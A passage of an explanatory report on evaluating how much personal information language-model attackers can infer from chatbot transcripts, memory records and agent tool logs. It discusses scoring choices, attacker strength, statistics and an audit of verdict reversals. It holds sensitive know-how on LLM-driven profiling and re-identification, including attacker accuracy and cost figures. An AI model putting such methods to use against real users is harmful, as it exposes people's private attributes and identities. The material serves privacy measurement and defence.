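Without clipping, a user would score −9 if the attacker's probability for their true value fell from 0.9 to zero, and that score would cancel out nine users about whom the attacker became certain. But clipping also gives a score of zero both to a text that reveals nothing and to one that convinces the attacker of a wrong value.

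The results below are for patients' sex, with the log loss converted to bits. The last column gives SWAP's rank among eight versions of the texts, where 1 is the most private.

| Measure | SWAP | Blacking out | SWAP's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped score | 0.241 | 0.495 | 1 |
| The same score without clipping | −0.608 | 0.285 | 1 |
| Attacker's accuracy | 25.8% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Brier error | 0.723 | 0.242 | 1 |
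| Log loss | 20.9 bits | 1.9 bits | 1 |
| Distance of AUC from 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.237 | 6 |

The attacker counts as misled when its probability for the true sex falls at least 5 points below the prior. SWAP misled the attacker on 74% of the entries, and blacking out the words did so on 26%. Removing the clipping makes the problem worse, because each false belief then further improves SWAP's score.

AUC is the exception because its distance from 0.5 stays the same when the labels are reversed. SWAP's AUC was 0.18, so the attacker usually gave women a higher probability of being male than it gave men. Reversing its ratings would raise the AUC to 0.82, separating the sexes better than the attacker could from the text with the words blacked out.

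The researchers then told the attacker what SWAP does and repeated the test. The average probability of the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769, and the attacker favoured the true sex in 80% of cases. The texts were the same in both tests, so the information was already there in the first, and the original score reflected the attacker's ignorance of the editing rule.

Duong and colleagues had expected the clipped score to favour SWAP on a second collection, 144 court judgments, as well. SWAP came fourth on that score, though it still came first on Brier error and log loss. The log loss also depends on the minimum probability. On the medical texts, SWAP's log loss was 20.9 bits with a minimum of one in a trillion, but it is 18.6 bits with a minimum of one in a billion. For this reason, they consider the Brier error safer than log loss, but it rewards misleading the attacker just as the other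 scores do.

### Lies and wrong guesses in conversations

Ordinary conversations can mislead an attacker even though nobody has swapped the pronouns in them. A user might lie about their age, or the assistant might misjudge their job, as when it took the security guard for a nurse. The guard's own messages might still mention patrols and a control room.

Such errors can hide a difference between assistants. Suppose the tested assistant names the wrong occupation for some users, and for 5% of all users this turns what would have been a correct guess by the attacker into a wrong one. The attacker's accuracy falls from 46% to 41%, and the excess leakage falls from 9 points to 4. The assistant appears to leak less because it made mistakes, although users told it just as much.

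To detect this, the evaluator can repeat the attack after telling the attacker that the assistant's remarks about the user may be wrong. If accuracy returns to 46%, the users' messages still contained the answers. The evaluator can also compare the probability given to each user's true value with the prior, and count how many users' probabilities rose, stayed about the same or fell. Duong and colleagues did this with a margin of 5 points. Without these separate counts, an average near zero could come from a mix of many exposed users and many misrepresented ones.

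One reasonable objection is that if an adversary obtains the transcript and infers the wrong age, the lie has worked. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) lists obfuscation and strategic deception among the established privacy defences. SWAP is also an unusually easy deception to undo, because it follows one fixed rule. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the rule wouldn't reverse an editor that chose a value at random. Nor would it reveal the real age of a user who made one up on the spot.

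A low score therefore accurately estimates how often an uninformed adversary would label users correctly, but it is misleading when the evaluator presents it as the amount of information in the conversation. How long the protection lasts also depends on what else the adversary can find. A false age may fool someone who has only the chat, but not an insurer who can compare it with the date of birth on an application form.

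## How the attacker's strength changes the result

If an attacker correctly names far more occupations with the transcripts than without them, the transcripts contain information about occupation. If it does no better with them, the evaluator learns much less, because the transcripts may reveal nothing or this attacker may have missed what they reveal.

A measured gain is a lower bound on what the transcripts reveal, provided the sample is large enough to rule out luck and the attacker didn't learn the true values some other way. Later attacks can reveal leakage that earlier ones missed, but their failure doesn't invalidate a sound earlier success. On the Reddit comments, an evaluator with only the smallest Llama-2 would have measured 51% accuracy, although GPT-4 could get 85.5% from the same text.

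Sometimes a single experiment shows that an attacker is failing to use all the information in its input. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models guess 17 attributes of simulated users from logs of an AI agent's requests to outside services, such as map searches, and the results that came back. The attacker got 26.3% right from the full logs but 27.7% with the results removed. An ideal attacker would ignore unhelpful text, so the full logs must contain enough information to get about 27.7% right, and the 26.3% score underestimates what they reveal. When the attacker saw only which services the agent had used and in what order, it got 14.5% right, less than the 18.0% it got with no log at all.

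Huang and colleagues measured inference with one attacker, GPT-5.6 Luna, which is older than some of the assistants whose replies it read. A stronger attacker might have found cues in those replies that Luna missed.

### A fresh attacker succeeds where the first one failed

A failed attack is especially weak evidence when someone has designed the text to defeat that attacker. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, demonstrated this with small neural networks trained on tweets. One part of each network, the encoder, turned a tweet into a list of numbers. Another part used the numbers for a simple task, such as judging whether the tweet was positive or negative. The researchers wanted the numbers to be useful for the task but to reveal nothing about the writer's race, gender or age:

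1. They trained an adversary, another small network, to predict the attribute from the numbers.
2. At the same time, they adjusted the encoder so that the task succeeded and the adversary failed.
3. Once training was over, they left the encoder alone and trained a fresh attacker on its numbers. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets.

Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one test on race, the adversary ended at 49.0%, which suggests that the encoder had removed everything. The fresh attacker reached 56.0%. The adversary ended at about 50% in the other tests too, but the fresh attacker always did better:

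| Task and attribute | Fresh attacker, ordinary encoder | Fresh attacker, encoder trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender, the ordinary encoder's numbers beat chance by 10 points, and the training removed less than 2 of those points. In the first test, the fresh attacker did even better (59.7%) on tweets not used in the training.

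Using a stronger adversary during training didn't reliably lower the fresh attacker's accuracy. Using five adversaries at once reduced its accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%. But with one much larger adversary, its accuracy on age was 60.2%, slightly higher than with no adversary.

Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that researchers should check it with a separately trained attacker. The same problem can arise when a developer adjusts an assistant's replies until a particular attacker model no longer detects the attribute, because a different attacker may still detect it. The final evaluation should use an attacker that the developer didn't use while making the changes.

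### Why the excess can grow and then shrink

It might seem that a stronger attacker would always find a larger difference between two assistants. Suppose three attackers read the same two sets of conversations:

| Attacker | Tested conversations | Comparison conversations | Excess leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Middling | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Strong | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

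These scores could come from 100 users in each set whose conversations reveal the attribute in different ways. The example leaves out lucky guesses for simplicity.

| What the conversation contains | Tested | Comparison | Who gets it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain statement | 30 | 20 | All three attackers |
| An obvious cue | 30 | 15 | The middling and strong attackers |
| A subtle cue | 30 | 50 | Only the strong attacker |
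| No usable cue | 10 | 15 | None |

The tested assistant mostly led users to be more explicit about things they would have hinted at anyway. This helps the middling attacker a great deal. The strong attacker could already infer attributes from the hints, so it gains only from the five users who would otherwise have given no usable cue.

The weak attacker scores close to the floor, which is the score it would get without any conversation. It misses most cues in both sets, so it can't detect much of a difference between them. The strong attacker scores close to the ceiling of 100%. It gets 85% on the comparison conversations, so its excess can be at most 15 points, and it is 5 points, or 33% of that maximum. The middling attacker's excess is 25 points out of a possible 65, or 38%. The two attackers' normalised scores are therefore much closer together than their raw excesses.

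Each of the three figures is correct for an attacker of that strength. But a report that gave only the strong attacker's excess of 5 points would sound reassuring even though 90% of the tested assistant's users are exposed. High leakage in both sets means that switching assistants would protect few people from a strong attacker, and that deleting transcripts sooner would probably do more. The report should therefore give both accuracies as well as the difference.

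When scores are near the ceiling, an evaluator can still compare the assistants by making the task harder, for instance by using narrower age bands. The probabilities the attacker assigns may also show a difference between the assistants that its first guesses no longer show.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, provide a real example of the rise and fall, though their attackers tried to name people rather than guess attributes. The researchers generated 822 interviews about using AI at work from public information about real people, so they knew the right names. For 143 of the interviews, they compared the attackers' accuracy before and after redacting the passages that a trained model had marked as identifying:

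| Attacker | Original | Redacted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini without web search | 11.2% | 3.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with web search | 42.0% | 11.2% | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with web search, no reasoning | 86.0% | 32.2% | 53.8 points |
| Kimi K3 with web search and reasoning | 97.2% | 54.5% | 42.7 points |

The redaction seems to achieve little against the first attacker because that attacker could identify few people even without it. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, already scored near the maximum on the original interviews. Its extra strength therefore mainly raised its score on the redacted ones, which narrowed the difference between the two scores.

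The ceiling exists partly because the researchers chose 143 interviews in which at least one attacker had already identified the person. On all 822 interviews, the five best attackers identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of people.

### Stronger attackers on the memory records

In the main experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, the attacker was the same model as the assistant, with reasoning switched off. The researchers then gave the records from after the last session to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and to Kimi K3, with reasoning switched on. They generated no new conversations, so only the attacker changed. These are the averages over the four assistants:

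| Attacker | With memory | Without memory | Excess leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own model | 59.3% | 53.3% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.3% | 58.5% | 7.8 points |
| Kimi K3 | 64.8% | 57.3% | 7.5 points |

The stronger attackers recovered more from both kinds of record, and the gap between the two kinds remained, growing slightly on average. The exception was GPT-5.6 Terra's records, where the gap was 8 points with Terra as the attacker, 9 with Gemini and 7 with Kimi K3. None of these scores is near 100%, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to have masked the effect of memory. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from reasoning.

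In the main experiment, Terra's score with memory was 9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's. Having the same attacker read both assistants' records helps show whether Terra was just the better guesser. Gemini scored 70% on Terra's records and 64% on Luna's, and Kimi K3 scored 69% and 62%, so most of the gap remains. However, each assistant's model also wrote the summaries in its records, so Terra's summaries may have been more revealing even if its users were no more open than Luna's.

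The instruction not to bring up users' attributes was also tested against the stronger attackers, this time on the two open models' records. With Gemini as the attacker, the instruction again reduced leakage from both models to the level without memory. Kimi K3 scored 62% on the records of Qwen3.8-27B with memory, 58% with the instruction added and 53% without memory. The instruction therefore left more than half of the leakage that memory had added, although it had removed almost all of it when Qwen was the attacker on its own records.

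### Reasoning

Letting a model reason for longer can make it a stronger attacker by helping it get more answers right or judge better which of its answers are right. Lermen and colleagues found mainly better judgment when they had models match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News. When the attacker kept only its most confident matches, so that 99% of them were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts with high reasoning effort and 36.0% with low effort. When 90% had to be correct, the results were almost equal (54.2% and 55.0%).

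An evaluation that forces the attacker to guess for every user could miss this kind of improvement. Accuracy on the attacker's most confident tenth of guesses would be more likely to show it.

In a harder test, where the attacker had only people's opinions about films, more reasoning helped at both levels. When 90% of the matches had to be correct, the attacker found 8.5% of the accounts with high reasoning effort and 5.2% with low effort.

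In Wen and Li's full set of interviews, more reasoning raised the share of people identified from 24.8% to 38.7% for GPT-5 Mini and from 38.9% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5 Mini with high reasoning effort did about as well as Terra with no reasoning, but took 127 seconds per interview instead of 13. A report that names the attacker model but not its reasoning setting omits a difference about as large as the one between these two models.

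### Training on labelled transcripts

Most of the attackers described so far are general models that work from instructions. An adversary with many transcripts and the true values of the users' attributes could train a specialised attacker instead. A company that runs a chatbot might have such data if its users fill in profiles.

Training the attacker helps most when the cues are specific to the system. That is probably why Xu and colleagues' trained classifier gained far more from the office messages than general language models did. It had learned which phrases went with which private fact in that simulation. When the cues depend on knowledge of the world, training on a modest dataset may not be enough. On the donated ChatGPT histories, Zaman and Garimella's trained classifier did worse on all three attributes than Llama 3.3 with no training on the task.

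Simulated users make it easy to train an attacker, but the attacker may learn habits of the model playing the users that real people don't share. The evaluator should also keep each user's conversations entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise, the attacker could recognise a user from training and repeat the attribute it was given for them.

### Background knowledge and web search

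An attacker may already have information about the people in the transcripts. Three of the open models that Wen and Li tested identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without web search, using only what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. These interviewees had all discussed themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, so the rates would be lower for most chatbot users.

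The adversary may also hold other records, such as the search histories that Zaman and Garimella compared with ChatGPT histories. The ChatGPT histories were the best source for education (a weighted F1 of 0.78) and voting preference (0.52). YouTube searches were best for religion (0.83) and Google searches for income (0.62). An adversary with all these records could use the best source for each attribute, but the prior should then also include the other records.

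Web search improved the results of all four models that Wen and Li tested with and without it. It could help with ordinary attributes too, since an attacker that had never heard of a hook turn could look it up. With simulated users, search can explain a local expression but can't find the person, so the test will understate the risk to real people who have a public profile. With real users, the search terms may reveal private details to the search company. The evaluator also has to keep the attacker from finding the answers online. Wen and Li blocked results from the Reddit forum where they had found their interviewees.

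A strong attacker can still produce a low score if it refuses to answer. Adding an instruction to protect privacy reduced the average accuracy of twelve attackers on the 143 original interviews from 75.1% to 21.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.5% to zero, yet the right name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose slightly, from 42.7% to 47.6%. Gemini's score of zero shows that it followed the instruction, but does not measure how well the interviews conceal people's identities.

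### People as judges of what a model could infer

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to rely on reading a few transcripts to judge whether a low score is right. In the study, 240 people in the United States each read four comments from SynthPAI, the collection of synthetic forum comments. The comments were chosen so that a model could infer one attribute from each. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes.

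The researchers counted an answer as right if the participant chose "likely" or "very likely" for an attribute that a model could infer. Participants were right 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). 8% of them got all four attributes right, compared with about 3% for random answers, and 14% got all four wrong, compared with about 13%.

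A second score also gave credit for rejecting attributes that a model couldn't infer. Participants averaged 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random answers and 0.50 for always answering "likely" or always answering "unlikely". They therefore beat the best strategy that required no reading by only 0.08.

People who used chatbots often did no better than others. Even after learning which attribute was exposed, participants hid it in only 28% of their rewrites, while ChatGPT, given the same information, hid it in 50%.

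These participants judged strangers' forum comments, and people may be more alert to cues about themselves. But the participants were also told in the survey to look for risks, and people in an ordinary chat get no such instruction.

The survey didn't ask people to guess the attributes, so it doesn't show that people are poor attackers. The labellers in the Reddit experiment inferred many attributes, and Lermen and colleagues argue that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would notice. A careful investigator is a useful second attacker on a small sample, but a quick reader's failure to notice anything revealing is weak evidence that a transcript is safe.

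### Which attacker to use

Evaluators can imitate a realistic adversary, such as a curious colleague or an insurer. This makes the score easy to interpret, but evaluators can easily underestimate what such a person could afford. The attacks by Duan and colleagues cost about 1 to 27 cents per log, depending on the model, and the web-searching agents used by Lermen and colleagues cost $1 to $4 per person. At those prices, a curious colleague could use almost any model on the market, so a realistic attacker is often close to the strongest one available to the public.

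Any claim that transcripts are safe should be tested with the strongest available attacker, because a stronger attacker might succeed where a weaker one failed. In a comparison of two assistants, however, both scores may be near the ceiling with that attacker, so the comparison should use at least two attackers of clearly different strength. If the excess is 25 points with one and 5 with the other, the score levels will help explain why.

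A stronger or more expensive attacker doesn't always change the result. Duan and colleagues ran four models on the same 4,000 logs:

| Attacker | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 25.3% | $64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.3% | $46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8% | $1,080 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.3% | $155 |

An evaluator could try several attackers on a sample and, if they agree this closely, use a cheap one for the rest. Their agreement doesn't prove that they found all the leakage, because they could all be missing the same cues.

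Evaluators who must use a local attacker could run both it and a stronger commercial attacker on simulated conversations, which expose no real person's data. The gap between their results would roughly indicate how much the local attacker misses on the real transcripts.

Another option is to test against several attackers. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested anonymised versions of 53 real interviews against three. After software had masked names and similar details, each attacker identified between 26 and 40 of the people. After an earlier method that rewrites text with a language model, each identified 10 to 12. The paper's own method reduced the number to between zero and seven, depending on the attacker and the version of the method. The three methods ranked in the same order against every attacker, but a test of name masking with only one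 attacker could have given a failure rate as low as 49% or as high as 75%.

A panel's worst case can mean either the score of the best single attacker or the share of users about whom at least one attacker was right. In one test, Wen and Li replaced identifying details in the 143 interviews with false ones. The average attacker then identified 34.2% of people and the best identified 56.6%, but at least one attacker succeeded for 99 of the 143 people, or 69.2%. The attackers succeeded with different people, so the best single attacker's score understated how many people at least one attacker could identify.

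When an attribute has few possible answers, at least one of twelve attackers will nearly always guess it correctly by luck, so the share of conversations with at least one correct guess is almost meaningless. The best single attacker's score is more useful. The evaluator should choose that attacker on trial conversations, because picking the highest of twelve scores on the main conversations would favour whichever attacker was luckiest.

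### Reading old transcripts with new attackers

Newer models can identify more people from the same transcripts. On the 143 original interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42.0% of people when given web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. A risk estimate based on the first result would have been far too low 15 months later.

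A leakage score applies to a particular attacker on a particular date, because later attackers may be able to infer more from the same transcript. This matters most for attributes that don't change, such as place of birth or a lifelong illness. If attackers can't infer someone's current employer from a transcript until five years from now, the person may have changed jobs by then.

Better attackers also make it hard to tell whether an assistant has improved. Suppose an old version of an assistant scored 40% with last year's attacker, and a new version scores 50% with this year's. The new version seems to leak more. The evaluator then gives the old version's transcripts to this year's attacker, which gets 55% right:

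| | Last year's attacker | This year's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's transcripts | 40% | 55% |
| New version's transcripts | Not tested | 50% |

With the same attacker, the new version leaks 5 points less. Leakage appeared to rise by 10 points because the attacker improved by 15 points while the assistant improved by 5. The evaluator should also repeat the attack on the old comparison conversations and measure the prior again, because a newer attacker model may guess better without reading anything.

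To make this possible, the evaluator has to keep the transcripts, the true values, the attacker's instructions and the lists of possible answers. Including one open model whose files the evaluator can store also helps, since a company may withdraw a commercial model. Running the stored model on each new assistant would fill the table's empty cell.

Keeping real people's transcripts for this purpose prolongs the risk that the evaluation is meant to measure, and it may break a promise to delete them. Simulated conversations avoid that problem. But if the evaluator publishes them with their true attribute values, later models may learn the answers in training and appear to be better attackers than they are. The evaluator can check for this by keeping some of the conversations unpublished. If a new attacker does much better on the published conversations than on similar unpublished ones, it was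 probably trained on the answers.

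## Testing whether the verdict holds

In the worked example from the start, the attacker named 46% of occupations from the tested conversations and 37% from the comparison conversations. Whether the 9 points could be luck depends on the number of users and on how each user's two results line up. Suppose 200 simulated users took the same requests to both assistants:

| | Comparison conversation: right | Comparison conversation: wrong | Total |
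|---|---|---|---|
| Tested conversation: right | 60 | 32 | 92 |
| Tested conversation: wrong | 14 | 94 | 108 |
| Total | 74 | 126 | 200 |

For 154 of the 200 users, the attacker's success was the same with either assistant. Among the other 46, the attacker inferred the occupations of 32 only from transcripts with the tested assistant and of 14 only from transcripts with the comparison assistant. The excess is therefore 18 users, or 9% of the 200.

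### An interval for the difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The same reasoning works for users:

1. Give each user +1 if the attacker was right only about the tested conversation, −1 if it was right only about the comparison conversation, and 0 otherwise. The average is 18/200, or 0.09.
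2. Divide the standard deviation of these 200 numbers (0.47) by the square root of 200. The result, 3.3 points, is the standard error, which is roughly how far the average from a sample of this size tends to fall from the true one.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average. This gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 15.5 points.

Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference about 95% of the time. This one excludes zero, so the evaluator has good evidence that the tested assistant leaks more, but the excess could be as small as 2.5 points.

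A coin-toss argument leads to the same verdict. If the assistants leaked equally, each of the 46 users would be equally likely to fall on either side. A split at least as uneven as 32 to 14 would then occur about 1.1% of the time.

An evaluator who treats the two sets as unrelated groups gets a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval of about −0.6 to 18.6. The excess is still 9 points, but the interval now includes zero. This calculation ignores that some users tell any assistant what they do and others tell none, which affects both scores in the same way. Pairing removes that variation, and Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data.

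Pairing isn't possible when each person talks to only one assistant, as in the trial by Zhan and colleagues. That design would need about 430 people per assistant to match the precision of the 200 paired users.

### Resampling users instead of guesses

Guessing 24 attributes for each of 200 users gives 4,800 guesses about each assistant's conversations. Guesses about the same user are not independent, because a talkative user may reveal many attributes at once and a terse one none.

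Suppose the attacker guesses ten attributes for each of 200 users, and the excess is 3 points. If the 2,000 paired results were independent, the interval might be 0.9 to 5.1 points. If results for the same user had a correlation of 0.2, it would widen to −0.5 to 6.5 points. If each user's ten results always matched, they would provide no more information than a single result.

Miller analyzed a reading test with several questions about each passage and found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

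Bootstrapping, a form of resampling, can deal with the problem. A program draws 200 users at random, with replacement, from the original 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all of each drawn user's guesses, for both assistants, and recalculates the excess. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Kaneko and colleagues did this 1,000 times with their 300 profiles. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

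Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average, where a formula is enough. Resampling is more useful for scores such as AUC or a weighted average over attributes.

### Repeating the conversation and the attack

A user can mention night shifts in one run of a conversation but not in the next, and an attacker can give different answers when shown the same transcript twice. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

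The interval of 2.5 to 15.5 already reflects this randomness, because it affected each user's results. Repetition can narrow the interval, but what the evaluator repeats matters. Suppose that in the 200-user example, lasting differences between users account for 23% of the variance, randomness in the conversations for 50% and randomness in the attacker for 28% (the shares are rounded):

| Design | Conversations | Attacker readings | Margin of error |
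|---|---|---|---|
| 200 users, one conversation per assistant, one reading | 400 | 400 | ±6.5 points |
| The same conversations, five readings each | 400 | 2,000 | ±5.8 points |
| 200 users, five conversations per assistant, one reading each | 2,000 | 2,000 | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 users, one conversation per assistant, one reading | 2,000 | 2,000 | ±2.9 points |

Running the attacker again on the same transcript reduces only the variance from the attacker's randomness. New conversations with the same users also reduce the variance between conversations, and new users reduce both of these as well as the variance between users. Simulated users are easy to create, so adding more of them is usually the better choice. Repeating conversations with the same users makes more sense when profiles are limited, but a few repeats are worth running anyway to estimate how much variance each source contributes.

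*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that in paired comparisons of models on ordinary benchmarks, randomness in the answers typically causes more variation than the choice of questions. When it does, repeating each question can help a great deal. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

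The evaluator should average a user's repeated results before calculating the interval, because five runs with one user don't count as five separate users. Miller also advises against making the model less random to get steadier scores. An attacker that gives the right answer 60% of the time would then always give it, and one that gives it 40% of the time never would. In one of his examples, reducing the randomness raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

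### Testing many attributes

If an evaluator tests 24 unrelated attributes and neither assistant leaks more about any of them, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. This figure is less exact when the attributes overlap, but there is still a risk of finding a difference where none exists.

Holm's method corrects for testing several attributes at once. The evaluator sorts the attributes by p-value, from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistants leaked equally. With four attributes, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its limit, and that attribute and all later ones fail. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so two attributes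 pass, compared with three without the correction.

Duong and colleagues applied Holm's correction to 42 comparisons between differently edited texts. Of the 21 differences whose 99% intervals excluded zero, 17 remained significant at the 1% level after the correction.

The occupation result in the worked example has a p-value of 0.011. If occupation is one of 24 attributes and has the smallest p-value, its p-value has to be below 0.05/24, or about 0.002, and it isn't. If the evaluator named occupation as the main attribute before seeing any guesses, no correction is necessary and the verdict stands. The evaluator therefore has to report which of these happened.

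### What the sample could have missed

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. Written for users, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here V is the variance of the paired differences (0.22 in the example), and δ is the smallest true difference that the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Solving for δ gives these approximate values:

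| Users | One attribute named in advance | Smallest p-value among 24 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 points | 18 points |
| 200 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 4 points |

With 200 users, the example evaluation could only just detect an excess of 9 points. If the true excess is 9 points, nearly a quarter of repeat evaluations with 200 new users would miss it. They would more often miss an excess of 5 to 8 points, the range Kaneko and colleagues found for memory.

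An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't show that two assistants leak equally. To claim equality, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes its margins in advance. The 200-user design can't show equality to within 3 points, because its interval extends 6.5 points in each direction.

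Duong and colleagues used a margin of 2 points on their clipped score, multiplied here by 100. On the medical texts, one of the comparisons that showed no clear difference met this margin. With 144 court judgments, they could not reliably detect differences below about 4 to 9 points, so they treat the unclear results there as a sign of too little data.

### Reversed verdicts and unsupported ones

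A confidence interval accounts for sampling variation, but not for the choice of attacker or prompt wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that ordinary intervals omit disagreement between judge models and sensitivity to the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a language model judging answers agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, and that different judge models agreed with each other 76% of the time. Running one attacker repeatedly would miss disagreement between different attacker models.

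The evaluator can vary such choices one at a time and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a second attacker reads the 200 users' conversations and finds an excess of 6 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 12.5. This interval includes zero, so the second result doesn't statistically support the verdict, but both attackers' estimates are positive and compatible with each other. Testing more users would probably settle the matter.

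If the second attacker instead finds −8 points, with an interval of −14 to −2, the verdict has reversed. Testing more users won't resolve the disagreement, because the two attackers are detecting different signals. The evaluator has to report both results and say which adversary each one represents.

### An audit of 988 comparisons

Duong and colleagues measured how often each kind of change happens. They used the medical texts and court judgments from their swap test, along with 281 synthetic forum posts from SynthPAI. Each collection came in eight versions, produced by different ways of hiding personal information. The researchers kept these versions fixed while changing how they measured leakage.

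For each pair of versions, the verdict was that the first leaked more, the second leaked more, or the data could not separate them, meaning the 99% interval included zero. Most comparisons used three measures: the clipped score, the share of cases in which the attacker became noticeably more confident in the true value, and the share in which its confidence moved noticeably in either direction.

| What the researchers changed | Comparisons | Verdicts changed | Verdicts reversed |
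|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker family | 504 | 124 (25%) | 5 |
| Whether a fall below the prior counts as zero or as negative | 84 | 11 (13%) | 0 |
| How the question describes the person | 45 | 3 (7%) | 0 |
| Order of the possible answers | 252 | 13 (5%) | 0 |

The other 103 comparisons concerned abstentions and which people to include, and none of them reversed either. As a control, the researchers repeated the resampling with new random draws, which changed 1% to 4% of verdicts. The 5% for answer order is therefore not far above the variation from random resampling.

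The attackers were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B. Changing the attacker altered a quarter of the verdicts, but in 119 of the 124 changes, the verdict only gained or lost statistical support. The median shift was also small, at 2.4 points on the clipped score. On the court judgments, however, the overall rankings of the versions agreed only moderately across attackers (0.42 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

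One comparison accounts for two of the five reversals. The researchers' own editing program, SACC, replaces revealing words with neutral ones, such as "they" for "he", and a variant of it blacks the words out. On the court judgments, blacking out leaked 2.2 points more than replacement when GPT-4o-mini was the attacker and 4.2 points more with Qwen, but 2.3 points less with Llama. All three differences had statistical support. Blacking out also leaked less with a fourth attacker, GPT-4.1-mini, so a report based on any one attacker would have overstated how certain the result was.

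### Answer order, abstentions and the prior

When GPT-4o-mini had no text and had to choose between "male" and "female", it tended to pick whichever came first. The researchers asked each question eight times, shuffling the options each time. When the true answer came first in four of the eight, the attacker's average probability for it was 0.50. When it came first in seven, the average was 0.87. An uneven shuffle can therefore be mistaken for prior knowledge. For attributes with two values, the evaluator can avoid this by using each order equally often.

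The treatment of abstentions had a larger effect than any other choice in the study. GPT-4.1-mini, this time allowed to reason briefly before answering, declined to answer 2% of the time on the original medical texts and 22% of the time on the versions SACC had edited. SACC lowered leakage by 9.5 points when the researchers left abstentions out, and by 25.0 points when they counted each abstention as a case where the model learned nothing. Leaving abstentions out discards many of the cases in which the editing worked.

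Counting abstentions also changed the result of a comparison between SACC and a rival program that replaces revealing words with broader terms. The rival leaked 4.9 points less than SACC when abstentions were left out, but only 2.0 points less when they were counted, and only the larger difference was statistically supported.

The researchers also tried other priors on the medical texts. One was the attacker's guess from a copy of each document with every listed word blacked out. It reversed three of nine verdicts, all in favour of blacking out over rewriting. But this copy was identical to the blacking-out variant's output on 1,009 of the 1,249 documents, so that variant was bound to score close to zero. With a prior based on deleting the words, one of the nine verdicts lost support and none reversed.

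A prior should therefore never come from one of the things being compared. The difference in accuracy between two assistants doesn't depend on the prior.

### Two verdicts that reversed on sex alone

The main score for the medical texts averaged two attributes, sex and occupation. The occupation results were hard to interpret because the software that had first cleaned the texts often used an occupation placeholder to replace doctors' jobs or words that weren't jobs, such as "head" and "hand".

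Of seven comparisons with SACC, two reversed when the researchers looked at sex alone. Positive numbers mean that the other program leaked more than SACC:

| Program | Sex and occupation | Sex alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, which paraphrases the whole text | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |
| A language model told to hide the same attributes | −2.6 points | +3.9 points |

All four differences had statistical support. These reversals are separate from the five in the audit, which kept the same set of attributes. Scoring on sex alone would have made the researchers' own program look better. They published both results but kept the average as the main one because they had chosen it before scoring any program.

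Adaptive's 5.4-point lead had another weakness. Its paraphrases often removed the phrase the question used to refer to the patient, so the attacker received only a vague description. When the attacker received the same description for every program, the lead shrank to 2.4 points and the evidence no longer supported it.

### Answers about the wrong person

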